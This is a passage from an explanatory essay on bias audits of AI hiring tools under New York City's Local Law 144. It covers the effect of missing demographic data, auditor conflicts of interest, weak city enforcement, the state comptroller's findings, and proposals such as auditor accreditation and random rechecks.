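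Missing answers about race and sex can also change the impact ratio. Suppose another 30 people had applied to the shop without stating their sex. If all 30 were women, the ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.67 if none of them advanced, or rise to 1.04 if they all did. Gerchick and colleagues did similar calculations for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which they concede is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures count the ratios that could be below 0.8 and don't estimate how many probably are.

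JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington published audits of HireVue tools that seem to report the same results. DCI Consulting Group did all of them, and many of the figures are identical. This may be legal, since New York City lets auditors pool data from several employers. DCI Consulting's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2024), an audit of HireVue's adaptability score for interns and new graduates, used data from applicants across the United States. It compared groups at both boundaries between HireVue's three tiers, which is more informative than using the median score.

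Two of the six researchers on *Auditing the Audits* work for the ACLU, which represents D.K. in her complaint against HireVue and Intuit. The paper's data and code are public, so companies can check any findings they dispute.

### The auditors' account

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* between July 2023 and January 2024. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the reports. Others prepared companies for an audit, advised them on fixing problems, or certified that somebody else's audit was sound. Several sold more than one of these services, and two said the wider advisory work paid better than the audits.

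An auditor who hopes to sell advice to a client has a reason not to upset it. Two interviewees pointed out that American law forbids financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Local Law 144 has no such explicit ban. One auditor defended close cooperation because clients with better data practices made a better audit possible. That is a fair point, but a different firm could help clients improve those practices. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the auditor, which the city's rules clearly forbid.

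The interviews also show how easily an auditor could produce a favourable result. One interviewee said that the city's guidance barely covers sampling, so a dishonest auditor could pick rows of data that gave "stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women. Auditors reported that some of their peers still guessed race or sex from names, despite the city's ban. Honest auditors had trouble getting data at all, because vendors resisted, citing non-disclosure agreements.

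But some audits did change clients' behaviour in ways that the published ratios don't show. One auditor said that clients who had shared little data gave full access once the first results showed a problem. Another said the law had led clients to document their AI systems and discuss how they should use them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The *Harver SSP Public Summary*, an audit of a hiring tool from the vendor Harver, acknowledges that there are no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms. Its auditors reviewed the company's own bias testing by inspecting documents, interviewing employees and observing parts of the testing. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", even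 when data on race or sex was missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### One problem or seventeen

In June 2025 Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that her agency, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to address this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said the department had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

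The shortage of complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law, because applicants seldom know what software assessed them, and those who complain may not get through. Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

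The comptroller's December 2025 report covered the law's first two years of enforcement and called the city's system ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. The 17 are unproven, and one company could account for several.

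The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain. So even a perfect review of them would have missed every employer that published nothing. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, whose own audits were probably among those under review.)

The city accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, monitor the yearly audits and make more use of its technology office. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had found. It argued that its resources were limited and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it was unlikely to find much evidence without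 looking for violations.

The department's attitude has changed since then. Sam Levine, who became commissioner in early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale, he has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes his AI strategy as emphasising enforcement of existing laws. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warns employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk.

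The city doesn't appear to have announced any fines under Local Law 144. As of June 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions. Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller found that enforcement actions were rare and that the department didn't check whether companies had fixed the problems.

### Does independence help?

A vendor's employees have a reason to test its product leniently. Hiring an outsider only partly solves this problem, because the outsider wants to be hired again. Brookings notes that the more thorough of the two 2020 audits came from academics with other sources of income, and the weaker one from a firm that depended on such fees. Two cases can't establish a rule, but other industries provide more evidence. Groves and colleagues cite research in which independent third-party audits tended to be better than internal ones. Wright and colleagues cite studies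 of air pollution in which third-party auditors reported false data. Independence seems to help, but less when the company under audit controls the payment.

Independence alone doesn't prevent selective disclosure. ORCAA was independent, but HireVue controlled who could read ORCAA's report. The Northeastern auditors' contract let them publish whatever they found. In New York City, employers post their own results, and some evidently didn't. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit every audit to the city, which would publish them all in one place. Requiring auditors to file directly would be better still, because clients couldn't hide results they disliked.

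Supporters of independent audits also hope that they will give the public good reason to trust hiring tools. So far, companies have often claimed more than their audits supported. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another vendor's dashboard showed green for every result, but all the results came from test data. An applicant might understandably trust such a tool more than an unaudited one, even though the audit gives them no good reason to. Opponents of a mandate are therefore right to warn that weak audits create false assurance.

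The financial cost is less clear. The calculation is cheap, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino have built software that automates it. Getting data from vendors and advice from lawyers takes more effort, and one auditor complained of delays when the city switched its formula from average scores to the median. The employer that stopped using its tools in New York also bore a cost. Whether its applicants lost anything depends on whether its recruiters were fairer than the software.

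Trade secrets are a weak objection to audits. Pymetrics let outsiders study its source code on a system it controlled and publish their findings, while keeping the code and data confidential. The calculation the city requires doesn't need any code. Candidates' privacy is a better reason for caution, but some auditors already work with limited data through a controlled connection.

The best-supported objection is that the standards are too weak. The audit based on random numbers and the declarations that tools had "passed" without most of the relevant data both support it. This objection applies more to the city's version of the mandate than to mandates in general, because a rule could ban invented scores, require results at the employer's real cut-off and make auditors report how the missing data might change those results. Hilliard and colleagues, who work for an audit firm, agree that checking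 outcomes alone isn't enough and call for expertise from law, psychology and computer science.

### Internal tests, accredited auditors and regulators

Internal testers can act before anyone is harmed. Pymetrics retrained or abandoned models that failed its test before they scored any applicants. An auditor working from historical data examines decisions after applicants have been rejected. Internal testers also know the product and don't have to negotiate for data. But outsiders have to trust the company's account of the results, and the Workday case shows that a company can advertise its testing while its lawyers keep the results confidential.

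Accreditation would address bad auditing more directly. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) recommends formal evaluation and possibly accreditation of algorithm auditors, along with disclosure of key findings for peer review. Groves and colleagues suggest an oversight body like the one for American financial auditors. Such a body could bar a firm that invents candidates' scores, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an employer from choosing the most lenient accredited firm. The regulator might also have to assign the auditors, or at least require payment before the results, as in the pymetrics audit.

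Financial auditing is an imperfect model, though. Brookings notes that Ernst & Young failed to detect an alleged $2 billion fraud at the German company Wirecard, and that the American body overseeing financial auditors has made little use of its powers. Ernst & Young's reputation suffered when the fraud came out. An auditor that misses discrimination in a hiring tool runs a smaller risk, because rejected applicants see only their own results, which makes the discrimination harder to discover.

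A regulator doesn't need the vendor's business and can demand records. The UK regulator's audits showed the value of this when they found vendors guessing candidates' ethnicity. But being a regulator is not enough, since New York City's department found only one problem in 32 companies. The state comptroller's staff found 17 in the same companies, even though they mainly audit government bodies, so lack of expertise can't fully explain the department's result. The department had a written enforcement procedure and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but DLA Piper reports that it didn't follow the procedure or consult the office when it judged potential violations.

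A regulator could not audit every employer each year, but it could repeat some of the hired auditors' work. If the city rechecked a random 5% of audits, an auditing firm that did 20 audits a year would have a 64% chance of at least one recheck. The recheck would have to start from the original candidate records, because repeating the arithmetic in a published summary would not reveal that the scores came from a random-number function.
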